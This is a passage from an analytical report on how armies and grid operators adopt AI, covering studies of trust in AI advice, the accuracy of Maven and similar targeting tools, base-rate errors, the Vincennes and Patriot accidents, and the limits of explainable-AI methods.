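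The short reviews are weaker evidence of distrust. The Post reports that about 300 soldiers worked in the army's targeting centre in the early days of the war. If each had checked names for 12 hours a day, at an hour per name, they could have checked all 37,000 in a little over ten days. It would have taken longer because they had other work. The army could have waited but was unwilling to, and some officers thought the checks weren't worth the time.

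*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, suggests that officers hurried because of automation bias, pressure to approve large numbers of targets, and fatigue. These causes need different remedies. Training might help an officer who trusts the software too much, but it would do little for one whose superiors have told him to treat the software's output as an order, as Abraham's sources said happened.

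### Who trusts a machine over a person?

People in general may not prefer machines, even if leaders distrust their staff. Horowitz and Kahn tested this preference in 2022 with about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States.

Each person had to use the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. They practised on five pictures and learned after each one whether they were right. They then did ten timed rounds with part of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds, they received advice after answering and could change their answer.

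The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether they described the adviser as having had "extensive testing and training" or as still going through it, and whether the advice was right or wrong.

People changed their answers most often for the human when the advisers were said to be well tested, but more often for the AI when the advisers were said to be still in testing, so they did not consistently prefer the machine. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may think even unfinished software is better than a poorly trained analyst.

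Knowledge of AI also made a difference. The researchers combined people's knowledge, familiarity and experience into one index, then used a statistical model to estimate how likely they were to change an answer after AI advice. The chance was 20% for people at the bottom of the index, 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those at the top. People who had got every picture wrong in the practice rounds changed their answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who had got them all right.

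Changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake, though, because good advice can lead someone to drop a wrong answer. Changes in these figures therefore show how much people relied on AI, but are only indirect evidence of whether they relied on it too much.

In the same survey, about 46% of respondents agreed that AI in general was, on balance, more accurate than humans, and 43% called it dangerous, so some presumably believed both.

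### What West Point cadets did differently

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 respondents to the earlier survey who were 25 or under and had attended university. To see who followed bad advice, they looked at the easier rounds, where a careful person could work out the right answer from the picture.

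| | West Point cadets | Young adults from nine countries |
|---|---|---|
| People | 236 | 702 |
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Adjusted rate of following wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The adjusted rates are about twice the raw ones because they come from a different set of rounds. The 3.9% is a share of all 516 rounds, including those in which the AI was right and could not mislead anyone. The researchers decided at random whether the AI's advice would be right or wrong, so it was probably wrong in about 258 rounds. Twenty mistakes in 258 rounds is 7.8%, close to the adjusted 8.3%. The same calculation for the young adults gives 18.0%.

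The adjusted figures come from a statistical model of 870 rounds in which the AI gave wrong advice. The model allows for differences in age, sex, attitudes to AI, background in AI and practice scores, and the cadets still did better. Adjusting for practice scores matters because the cadets were much better at the task to begin with. They got 77% of the practice pictures right, compared with 52% for the young adults, which is about what guessing would produce.

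The figure of about 45% for rejecting correct advice is less reliable, because it probably includes many cadets who already had the correct answer and kept it. If the AI was right in about 258 of the cadets' rounds, 229 rejections would mean that they refused good advice almost 90% of the time. But the cadets got 77% of the practice pictures right, so they would usually have had the right answer already and no reason to change it. Kahn and colleagues say they looked at advice that contradicted the first answer, but this is hard to reconcile with their totals. They acknowledge that some people may have kept their answers out of confidence rather than distrust of the AI.

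The cadets were more likely than the young adults to find AI exciting and to think it had many beneficial uses, but they were less convinced of its accuracy. When asked whether AI is more accurate than humans, more cadets disagreed than agreed, by 6.9 percentage points, while more young adults agreed than disagreed, by 26.6 points.

Both groups treated advice from an AI much like advice from a person. The cadets changed their answers 6.5% of the time after AI advice and 6.1% after human advice, while the young adults changed theirs 12.1% and 11.1% of the time. Neither difference was statistically significant. Testing mattered more to the cadets, who changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the adviser had supposedly been well tested and 4.6% when it supposedly had not.

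Cadets trusted a system more when it was labelled as tested. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of good judgement, since a tested system should deserve more trust. In the experiment, however, the label was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so the result shows that cadets respond to a claim of testing. That response is sensible if the claim is true, but a supplier could also get it by exaggerating how well a system had been tested.

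The researchers suggest that military education may explain the cadets' better results, but they can't show that it does, because West Point selects its students rather than admitting them at random. The cadets also took the test three years after the young adults, by which time ChatGPT had made AI familiar to many more people. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited took part, and those who did received a small amount of course credit.

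### Officers and grid operators

Paul Lushenko studied attitudes to AI in the US military in 2025 with a conjoint experiment, in which people judge descriptions of systems whose features vary at random. This lets the researcher estimate how much each feature affects their opinion. Kahn and colleagues summarise this experiment and an earlier study of cadets by Lushenko and Robert Sparrow as showing that military respondents trust AI in theory but take a "conservative" view of how to use and oversee it. Cadets have not yet commanded anyone, so their answers may differ from those of serving officers.

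A conjoint experiment is better than the aircraft task at showing what officers want from a system, such as more human supervision. It can't show how often they would follow wrong advice, because they are judging a system they haven't used.

Anderson and colleagues found scepticism among grid operators, which suggests that operators are more inclined to doubt a machine-learning assistant than to defer to it. To test this fairly, researchers could give operators a problem like the overloaded line between Seattle and Renton, let them choose a remedy, and then show them the assistant's recommendation. If half the recommendations were wrong, the researchers could count both the good ones operators rejected and the bad ones they accepted.

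### Why individual trust doesn't explain what institutions buy

These studies measure how individuals respond to advice, but the people who use a system often have no say in buying it. A general who fully trusts their own judgement can still buy AI because they doubt their subordinates'. Conversely, most of the cadets could doubt that AI is more accurate than people and still have to use it, because Hegseth's memo orders the Pentagon to adopt AI.

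The findings also don't determine what a buyer should do. A commander who learns that staff reject good advice might make it harder for them to overrule the system, while one who learns that they accept bad advice might add a second reviewer or decide not to buy. Kahn and colleagues also point out that an organisation can order its staff to trust software more than it deserves, in which case a survey of the staff would reveal nothing about the cause of that excess trust.

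Records made before a purchase would be better evidence. If a utility had found that its operators' switching errors caused many outages and then asked suppliers for software to prevent those errors, distrust of human judgement would be a convincing explanation. Researchers could also adapt the experiment suggested earlier for rivalry by telling one group of procurement officials about recent human errors in their organisation instead of about a rival's AI.

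## Are the machines better judges than people?

Statistical rules usually match or beat experts when similar cases keep coming up and someone records how each one turned out. Forecasting electricity demand meets those conditions, but deciding whether a stranger is a combatant usually doesn't. Human analysts outperformed Maven in the best-known comparison, but its figures date from 2024 and no newer public ones have replaced them.

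### Formulas against experts

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of predicting what people will do. A psychologist using the clinical method might talk to a patient and sense a risk of suicide, while one using the statistical, or mechanical, method would enter the patient's details into a formula or table. Meehl reviewed about 20 studies and found that formulas predicted at least as well as experts in nearly all of them.

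A later review, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found that mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average than human judgments. Mechanical prediction did substantially better in only 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. Aegisdottir (2006), a review of 67 studies, found a 13% gain in its strictest sample.

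A formula always gives the same answer for the same data, whereas a tired or hurried person may not. It also weights each fact by how well it predicted past outcomes, while experts may know which facts matter but misjudge how much. Many of the formulas were simple equations or tables, so an organisation could get some of this benefit without AI.

### Which decisions suit a formula?

Setting those weights requires many past cases with known outcomes, and future cases have to resemble them. Probasco and colleagues give the weather as an example of a problem that suits prediction, because people have long observed it with good instruments and it follows well-understood physical laws. Even so, forecasts are reliable only about a week ahead.

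A grid operator forecasts electricity demand every hour and soon learns how far off each forecast was. Conditions can still change suddenly, as they did in 2020, when the pandemic altered people's habits and models of shopping and traffic began to fail. A wave of new data centres could make demand forecasts fail too, but the operator would see the errors within hours and could correct the model.

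Power flows after a line failure are even easier to check, because physics determines the answer. In the earlier Seattle example, ordinary software checked the operator's mental arithmetic. An AI model that estimates the same flows faster can be tested against that software on thousands of cases.

War meets the conditions less often. A missile's point of impact follows from physics, but the enemy's next move depends on people who are trying to be unpredictable. Probasco and colleagues compare predicting such a move to predicting a coin toss, where more data can help establish that the coin is fair but not how the next toss will land. According to research they cite, few tactical models other than those based on physics have ever been adequately validated, but commanders receive them anyway.

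Outcomes can also stay unknown. An army that kills a suspected militant may never find out whether he was one. If it records every man it kills as a militant, its own data will make the software look accurate.

### Why an accurate classifier can be mostly wrong

Even with good data, a classifier can produce a poor list of targets if the people it looks for are rare. As an invented example, suppose that 20,000 of a territory's 1,000,000 people are combatants, and that a classifier flags 90% of them but also wrongly flags 5% of everyone else.

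| | Combatants | Civilians | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18,000 | 49,000 | 67,000 |
| Not flagged | 2,000 | 931,000 | 933,000 |
| Total | 20,000 | 980,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 27% of the people flagged are combatants. Civilians outnumber combatants by 49 to 1, so a small error rate among civilians produces more names than a high success rate among combatants. In general:

share of flagged people who are combatants = (r × s) ÷ (r × s + (1 − r) × f)

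Suppose 2% of a population are combatants, and a classifier flags 90% of them but also wrongly flags 5% of civilians. Combatants would then make up 27% of the people on its list (0.018 ÷ 0.067). For that share to reach 90%, the rate of wrongly flagged civilians would have to fall from 5% to about 0.2%.

A supplier could truthfully call this classifier 95% accurate, because it sorts 949,000 of the million people correctly. Software that flagged nobody would be 98% accurate. Buyers therefore need to ask what an accuracy figure measures. Abraham's sources reported that 90% of the Lavender selections that staff checked were correct, which corresponds to the 27% in this example, not the 90% of combatants caught.

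A second check helps if its errors are unrelated to the classifier's. If analysts reviewed the list with the same error rates, 16,200 combatants and 2,450 civilians would remain, so 87% of the people on it would be combatants. But if the analysts rely on the same phone data as the classifier, they may make the same mistake about a man carrying his brother's phone, and the review would remove far fewer civilians.

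A human analyst with the same error rates who screened the whole population would produce an equally bad list. But analysts don't have time to screen a million people, so they tend to start with those they already have reason to suspect, among whom combatants are more common. If the same classifier screened vehicles in an area where half belonged to the enemy, it would be right about 95% of those it flagged.

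### How accurate is Maven?

The most quoted figures on Maven's accuracy come from Bloomberg's 2024 reporting on the 18th Airborne Corps. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of that reporting, reports that Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects and the corps's analysts 84%. According to Nordot, the figures are for identifying tanks, and Maven's accuracy fell to 30% in snow. Neither summary gives the number of images or explains how the testers counted false alarms.

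The figures suggest that Maven was worse than analysts at judging an individual image, but the corps may still have been right to use it because software can search more footage. Suppose 1,000 tanks appear at random in a large collection of footage, and analysts have time to watch only a tenth of it. With 84% success, they would find about 84 tanks, while software that searched all the footage with 60% success would find 600.

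Analysts then have to sort out the false alarms. Kraus writes that more than half of Maven's early detections in Somalia were wrong. At that rate, finding the 600 tanks would also produce more than 600 false alarms. Checking more than 1,200 detections is still much quicker than watching all the footage, provided that the analysts do check them.

The drop in performance in snow fits a pattern in other accounts of Maven. In Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, Manson says the models weren't adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks at the start of the Russian invasion. Maven began to find things after US staff gathered more satellite images and had companies retrain the models overnight. The 60% figure therefore describes one version under particular conditions, and later versions may be much better.

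Claims about the current version don't include comparable numbers. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency says on its undated page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* that it is improving the models to "meet or exceed human" performance, but it doesn't say on which tasks they have reached that level. The agency has begun a pilot programme to accredit computer-vision models. If it publishes the results, they could provide the missing figures.

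Outside analysts are sometimes more confident. SCSP's *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026), from a US think tank on technology and national security, calls computer vision mature for spotting changes over wide areas and following objects such as ships and launchers, and says the problem is slow adoption. CSIS says Maven can speed up targeting without reducing the quality of judgement, since people can check the AI's labels. Being able to check the labels gives analysts a chance to catch errors, but it doesn't show how many they catch.

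Other tasks remain difficult, and a model that works on satellite images in an office may fail on a small boat. Manson told Bateman that automatic target recognition had not worked well on the autonomous drones the Pentagon was developing. Models trained on a large collection of images could sometimes recognise Chinese destroyers, but she told Hendrix that spray on a boat's camera could make the software lose track of a vessel.

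### Did better detection save civilians?

Some of Maven's developers believed it would prevent wrongful deaths. One told Manson that "the machine can't be worse than a human", according to Kraus. Another blamed Google's resistance to the project for a 2021 drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul, arguing that better AI would have prevented it.

Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026), an investigation for the civilian-harm monitor Airwars published jointly with The Intercept, found no evidence that early Maven reduced harm. It compares Somalia in the two years before and after the software arrived in December 2017. Alleged US strikes rose from 64 to 153, and the minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79 (Bot Mutiny, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data*, 2026).

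Much of the increase came from a larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The rate rose to 0.52, which accounts for the other 19 deaths. But President Trump had loosened the rules for strikes in part of Somalia shortly before Maven arrived, and the special forces there soon disconnected the software. The figures therefore can't show that AI caused the increase, but they don't support the claim that it saved lives either.

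A correct detection can still lead to a disputed killing. During the 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that people had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men. The survivor, Barakat, lost an arm. He said the men were friends driving him home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

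Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but finding it faster did not establish whether the people inside were a threat.

### Do people and AI do better together?

Most systems in targeting cells and control rooms combine people and machines, so operators rarely have to choose between them. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together.

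The researchers expressed the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores (the standard deviation). If a test's scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of −0.23 means the team scored 2.3 points lower on average.

In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), the same researchers had AI agents find and analyse a newer set of experiments, all involving generative AI such as language models. The results were similar.

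| | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 106 experiments | 420 papers |
| AI tested | Mostly not generative | Generative |
| Team compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Team compared with the better of people or AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

AI usually helped people, but on average the human-AI team did worse than the better of the two working alone. The change from −0.23 to −0.35 doesn't show that teams are getting worse, because the margins of error overlap and the experiments tested different tasks. The newer figure comes from only 171 comparisons, and the researchers checked just 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated process.

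The 2024 review found that the result depended on who was better to start with. When people were better than the AI, the team beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One set of experiments in the review gave people the same kind of help on different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
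| Spot fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

The gains and losses come from cases where the person and the AI disagree. If their errors are unrelated and people keep any answer on which both agree, both would be right 59% of the time in the bird task, and exactly one would be right another 36%. To reach 90% accuracy overall, people must have picked the right answer in about 86% of those split cases. By the same calculation, people in the hotel task picked the right answer in only about 60% of split cases, while always accepting the AI's answer would have been right in 69% of them.

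Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the software. If so, an AI adviser would help experts most, and weaker staff would be less able to correct it. An army that adopts AI because it thinks its analysts are poor judges can't count on them to catch the AI's mistakes.

One remedy is to divide the work instead of having a person review every answer. Only three experiments in the 2024 review did this, too few for a firm result. In the 2026 review, teams that divided the work did better, but the researchers caution that this doesn't prove the division was the cause.

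These averages are a poor guide to whether armies should remove people from targeting. Most of the experiments had nothing to do with war, and the newer review excludes simple classifiers. Where law or safety requires a person to decide, the relevant comparison is between people using AI and people alone, and AI generally helped. The measures also combine speed, accuracy and quality, so a large average gain could come from faster work, which would be worth little if it led to more wrongful strikes.

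### The Vincennes and the Patriots

Two military accidents show the danger of crews misreading a good automated system or relying on a bad one. Both involved weapons systems built long before modern AI.

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian patrol boats when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, published as the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). The Los Angeles Times reported at the time, in *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*, that the crew had misread data from the ship's Aegis defence system. The airliner was climbing in a civilian air corridor, but the crew concluded that it was descending towards them at the speed of a fighter jet.

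Fogarty wrote that stress, "task fixation and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, at first repeated the mistake publicly, saying that the plane was diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet. Fogarty found that it was at 10,000 feet and climbing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

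These findings differ from the account by Kahn and colleagues, in which the crew rejected a correct identification. In Fogarty's account, the crew misread accurate data while under fire. Better displays might prevent that mistake. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the Pentagon planned to change how Aegis showed approaching aircraft and to introduce psychological tests for operators.

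The Patriot, an American air-defence system, failed differently during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In March a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado, killing both crew members. Two days later a battery locked on to an American F-16 but didn't fire. A week after that, another Patriot killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18, according to SpaceNews' *Congress Wants More Details on Missile Defense Work*.

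The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, concluded that the Patriots had too much autonomy and that their crews should have played a larger part in choosing targets, SpaceNews reported. The system was also poor at telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones, and it couldn't combine its radar data with data from other sensors.

Crews relied on the Patriot system even though the Army already knew it had a problem identifying aircraft. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing which reported that too few aircraft were identified in earlier exercises and tests, and which recommended running the system manually.

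Enemy missiles were rare compared with friendly flights, which made the problem worse, as in the example of the million people. The Patriots appear to have shot down nine Iraqi missiles, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*, while coalition aircraft flew more than 41,000 sorties in a month. If the system had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have marked about four friendly aircraft as threats.

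Manual control is risky too, because a crew may have only moments to stop a real missile. Two accidents aren't enough to establish how often people or machines make mistakes, since nobody investigates the thousands of aircraft they identify correctly.

### Who should judge what

Whether distrust of human judgement is justified depends on the task.

| Task | Can people check the machine's record? | Better judge on current evidence |
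|---|---|---|
| Forecast tomorrow's electricity demand | Yes, within a day | Probably the machine, with staff watching for unusual conditions |
| Calculate power flows after a failure | Yes, against physics | Ordinary software; AI can help choose which cases to run |
| Search large amounts of video | Partly, by checking samples | The machine for volume, people for doubtful images |
| Decide whether a person is a combatant | Seldom | Unproven, and errors may never come to light |
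| Predict an enemy's next move | Rarely, and the enemy adapts | Neither is reliable |
| Respond to a rare blackout | Only in simulation | Unknown |

Utilities can compare people's judgment with software's more easily than armies can. They can simulate thousands of blackouts, give the same cases to operators and software, and count the mistakes each makes. An army can run this kind of test with tanks in snow, but an exercise can't reproduce a civilian population in which nobody knows for certain who the combatants are.

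## Why do buyers and operators believe they can follow a model's reasoning?

An army that can't check how often its software is right may look at the software's reasons instead. The Pentagon and power grid organisations have asked for AI that people can understand, but mostly as a requirement or a way to win users' trust. Of the organisations discussed here, only DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested the idea on thousands of people. Displayed reasons also encourage buyers and operators to believe they can follow a model's reasoning, because a clear explanation can make people feel they understand the model even when the explanation doesn't match how it reached its output.

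### What the Pentagon means by "traceable"

In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI, one of which is that AI should be "traceable". *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* defines this to mean that "relevant personnel" must have an "appropriate understanding" of the technology, its development and its methods of operation. The Pentagon also wants data sources and design documents that auditors can inspect.

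The principle requires relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the systems, but it isn't evidence that they do. It doesn't define "relevant" or "appropriate", and it doesn't require anyone to follow the reasoning behind a single output. An analyst who knows which pictures Maven's models were trained on, and that the models did badly in snow, could satisfy the principle without knowing why the software labelled a particular truck a rocket launcher. That general knowledge may be more useful than a displayed reason, because it helps the analyst decide when to doubt the label.

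In 2019, the Pentagon's advisers had proposed a narrower principle in the Defense Innovation Board's *DIB AI Principles supporting document*, which asked only that "technical experts" understand the systems. The final wording could also cover commanders and operators, though an official could still take it to mean engineers. Newspaper readers got a stronger version from the Associated Press' *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020), which said that the decisions of automated systems should themselves be traceable. This suggests that someone can retrace each decision.

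In 2023 the Pentagon tightened the language of its directive on autonomous weapons. The directive calls for technologies "explainable by relevant personnel" and for controls that trained operators can readily understand. Scharre (2023), of the think tank CNAS, noted that the word "explainable" was new and connected it to the spread of deep learning, which uses large neural networks that are hard to interpret. Read literally, the directive requires that personnel be able to explain the technology, not that the software explain itself. It covers weapons, so a program that only recommends targets may fall outside it.

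President Trump ordered an update to the directive in June 2026 (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans*). The same order seeks AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable (Edwards, 2026, *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*). Engineers can test for those qualities by watching what a system does, so a model could pass even if nobody could follow its reasoning.

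Pentagon policy also aims to build trust. In 2021 the department listed "warfighter trust" among six tenets for applying its AI principles. In 2022 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, signed a plan to put those principles into practice and spoke of building confidence among troops, the public and allies, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon unveils long-awaited plan for implementing 'responsible AI'*. A convincing display can produce confidence without understanding, and an office that wants both may settle for one.

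The principles and tenets still officially guide the Pentagon, although its 2026 strategy puts speed first, as ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* notes. But Alissa Czyz of the GAO explained in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that the tenets come from a memo rather than a binding instruction. Her team surveyed ten officials developing AI projects, and four said their projects' requirements weren't aligned with the tenets. The tenets cover much more than understanding, so those four systems aren't necessarily opaque. Progress on the wider plan has been slow, and Oliverio reports that 29 of its 64 efforts were still incomplete in April 2026.

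### DARPA's explainable-AI programme

DARPA ran its explainable-AI programme from 2017 to 2021. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Gunning (2016) presented the plan to researchers who might bid for the work. He told them that machine-learning models were hard for people to understand and that this would limit their usefulness. One slide showed a user asking "Why did you do that?" and "When can I trust you?" Another showed the intended result, a user thinking "I understand why" and "I know when to trust you".

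DARPA's explainable AI programme made understanding AI decisions a research goal. DARPA described explainable AI as essential if troops were to work effectively with AI "partners". According to work by Adamson, cited in *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), the programme assumed that researchers could show how AI decisions might be explained.

Gunning wanted users to trust AI "appropriately", which means relying on it when it is right and doubting it when it is wrong. By that standard, an explanation succeeds if it makes an analyst reject a bad recommendation. Gunning and Aha kept the same goal in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, which described the work under way.

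The plan also called for separate measures of three things that are easy to confuse. Researchers would ask users whether an explanation was clear, and test whether they could predict what the system would do next and whether they did their own task better. A supplier can show in a short demonstration that users find an explanation clear, but finding out whether they can predict the system takes an experiment.

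According to *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a presentation by Turek, a DARPA manager, about 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies. They preferred AI that explained its decisions to AI that gave only decisions. That preference helps explain why such systems are attractive, but people can prefer an explanation that doesn't improve their decisions.

In one study of pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), a common battlefield injury, software showed radiologists example images to explain its diagnosis. Turek reports that the radiologists could predict the algorithm's diagnosis better than they could predict the condition itself, so someone can learn to predict a model's diagnosis without learning whether the patient is ill.

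In *A Systems Approach to Achieving the Benefits of Artificial Intelligence*, the British researchers Pearson, Jolley and Evans (2018) argued that AI involved in combat decisions needs a high degree of trust, and therefore interpretability, because wrong decisions carry such high regret. They called interpretability an open research question.

### The case for explanations on the grid

ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, argued for explainable AI at an AI conference in February 2025. In *The Essential Role for Explainable AI (XAI) in AI/ML*, Tirupati and Fu (2025) listed "interpretable" and "traceable" among the requirements for grid software. Their reasons included regulatory compliance, legal disputes and maintaining the power supply. They also said that explainable AI mattered to ERCOT for trust and better decisions.

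Tirupati and Fu endorsed a demanding standard from NIST, the US standards institute, under which an explanation should correctly reflect how the system reached its decision. In their example, explanations could show how weather, time of day or prices influenced ERCOT's forecast of how much power large flexible customers will use. They expected this to improve forecasts and make the grid more reliable, but gave no measurements of these benefits.

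They also infer what influences the customers from what influences the forecast. If high prices usually come at 6 p.m., a model may rely on the time of day even though customers are responding to the price. An accurate explanation of the model would then give the wrong reason for the customers' behaviour. ERCOT can measure the forecast's errors within hours, so it doesn't need an explanation to find out whether the forecast works.

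The National Renewable Energy Laboratory, a US government laboratory, has proposed eGridGPT, a control-room assistant based on language models. In the design that Choi, Jain and colleagues (2024) describe in *eGridGPT*, an operator asks a question, and the model combines it with live grid data to propose actions. A digital twin, or simulated copy of the grid, then tests those actions. The operator sees only the options that pass and makes the final decision.

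In a list of safeguards, Choi and colleagues state that the design "will allow operators to understand the rationale" behind its outputs. They later warn that a lack of understanding hinders trust. Under limitations, they write that it "would also be useful" if the AI could explain how it developed its suggestions. The safeguard therefore depends partly on an ability that they treat as future research.

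The only results they present are from a different task, which didn't test whether an operator can follow the reasoning behind a recommendation. A language model matched equipment names in two grid databases within minutes, work that usually takes staff weeks.

The simulation is a stronger safeguard than the explanation. Like the physics-based checks described earlier, it could catch a bad proposal regardless of how the model arrived at it. It would be only as good as the simulated grid, but operators could rely on it without understanding the language model.

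A follow-up report, *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024), presents explainability as a way to promote "seamless interactions" between operators and AI. It compares concerns about generative AI to early unease about the electric light bulb, but also calls for rigorous testing. Tirupati advised on both laboratory reports, so ERCOT's case and the eGridGPT design aren't independent evidence of demand.

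### What explanation methods can show

The simplest approach is to use a model that people can read. Suppose a control-room alarm gives a score of 10 in normal conditions, 30 if wind power falls, 20 if demand jumps and 60 if both happen. Those four numbers are the whole model, so an operator can see how it produces every score. But a similar list for 20 yes-or-no inputs would need 1,048,576 entries. Short formulas and decision trees, which work through a series of questions, can stay readable with more inputs, though they may miss complicated patterns.

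For larger models, developers often use feature attribution, which divides an output among the inputs. One version uses a method that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing the gains from cooperation. It adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each adds:

attribution of an input = average over all orders of (score after adding it − score before adding it)

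When wind falls and demand jumps, the alarm score rises by 50, from 10 to 60. There are two possible orders.

| Order | Added by wind | Added by demand |
|---|---|---|
| Wind first | 30 − 10 = 20 | 60 − 30 = 30 |
| Demand first | 60 − 20 = 40 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
| Average | 30 | 20 |

Wind receives 30 and demand 20, which add up to the rise of 50. Ten inputs can be arranged in more than 3.6 million orders, so software usually samples some of them or uses a shortcut.

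Operators can easily misread the result. If the wind recovered, the score would fall by 40, from 60 to 20, but an operator who sees "wind: 30" might expect it to fall by 30. The separate effects of wind and demand add up to 30, and another 20 appears only when both happen. Shapley's method splits that 20 equally between them.

The attribution also doesn't show that the alarm is right. Suppose the wind hasn't dropped, but ice has jammed a sensor. The score is still 60, and wind still receives 30. The explanation describes the model correctly even though the alarm is false, and the operator has to check the sensor or compare it with another source to discover the error.

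Heat maps apply a similar idea to pictures by colouring the areas that most affected the result. Software can make one by covering part of the image and running the model again. If covering a truck's rear frame lowers its launcher score from 90 to 50, the map marks the frame strongly. If the map instead marks the concrete under the truck, the model may have learned to recognise parking areas. But the analyst can't tell from a mark on the frame whether the model responded to its length, its shadow or something else there.

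Developers can use such clues to improve a model. Turek describes a technique that compares the evidence behind a classification with the evidence the model used in training. It raised accuracy on a set of aircraft pictures from 87.5% to 88.9%.

*Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* notes that most explanation methods work after the fact on a model that remains opaque. Some fit a simpler model that approximates the original. If the simpler model matches the original's output in 95 of 100 cases, it can't correctly explain the other five, and those may be the unusual cases where an operator most needs help. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) warns that explainable models can be as opaque in practice as models without explanations.

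A chain of thought looks more like a person's reasoning. The text a language model has already written affects what it writes next, so the written steps can help produce the answer. They also give an operator claims to check, such as a calculation that one line would reach 140% of its limit. But the text may leave out some of what influenced the answer. The arithmetic could be correct even if the model made its recommendation because similar wording appeared in its training data.

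Researchers can also look inside a network for patterns of activity that correspond to something meaningful, such as a vehicle's shape, then change a pattern and see whether the output changes. This can show that the pattern affects the output, which a plausible written explanation can't. The work requires specialists and access to the model's internals, and it usually covers only part of a large network. A dispatcher with 15 minutes to fix an overload can't do it, and a customer who rents a commercial model often lacks the access.

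### Why a fluent reason persuades

People overestimate how well they understand things even when no AI is involved. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then to write out, step by step, how the devices worked. After trying, people lowered their ratings. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth.

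The illusion was weaker for facts, stories and procedures, where people can more easily tell what they don't know. It was stronger for devices with many visible parts relative to hidden ones. Seeing the parts apparently made people feel they knew how the parts worked together.

An explanation panel may have a similar effect, although the experiments didn't test AI. It shows a few factors and hides the rest of the calculation. An operator who reads that wind added 30 to the score and demand added 20 may feel that the alarm makes sense. Asking the operator what the score would be if the wind recovered would show whether they understand the calculation, much as writing out the steps did for the people in the study.

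Fluent language also leads people to believe they can follow a model's reasoning. A colleague who gives specific reasons for calling a truck a launcher has probably looked at the truck, so the reasons are some evidence of care. But a language model can write equally specific reasons whether or not they affected its answer. The reader may then judge the reasons by whether they sound right, so an analyst who knows that launchers have long rear frames may be convinced by a sentence that mentions one.

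That an explanation sounds right is weak evidence that it is accurate, because many explanations can fit the same decisions. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) points out that only one of them matches the system's underlying process. A reader who has seen only one explanation cannot tell how many others would fit equally well.

### Whose belief affects adoption?

Developers are best placed to know the limits of an explanation, but they also need people to accept their product. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) describes a team whose software used videos of infants to predict the risk of cerebral palsy. The software already worked when the team began looking for explanations that would win clinicians' trust. The developers feared that without such explanations, clinicians would discard the software and the team's years of work would be wasted.

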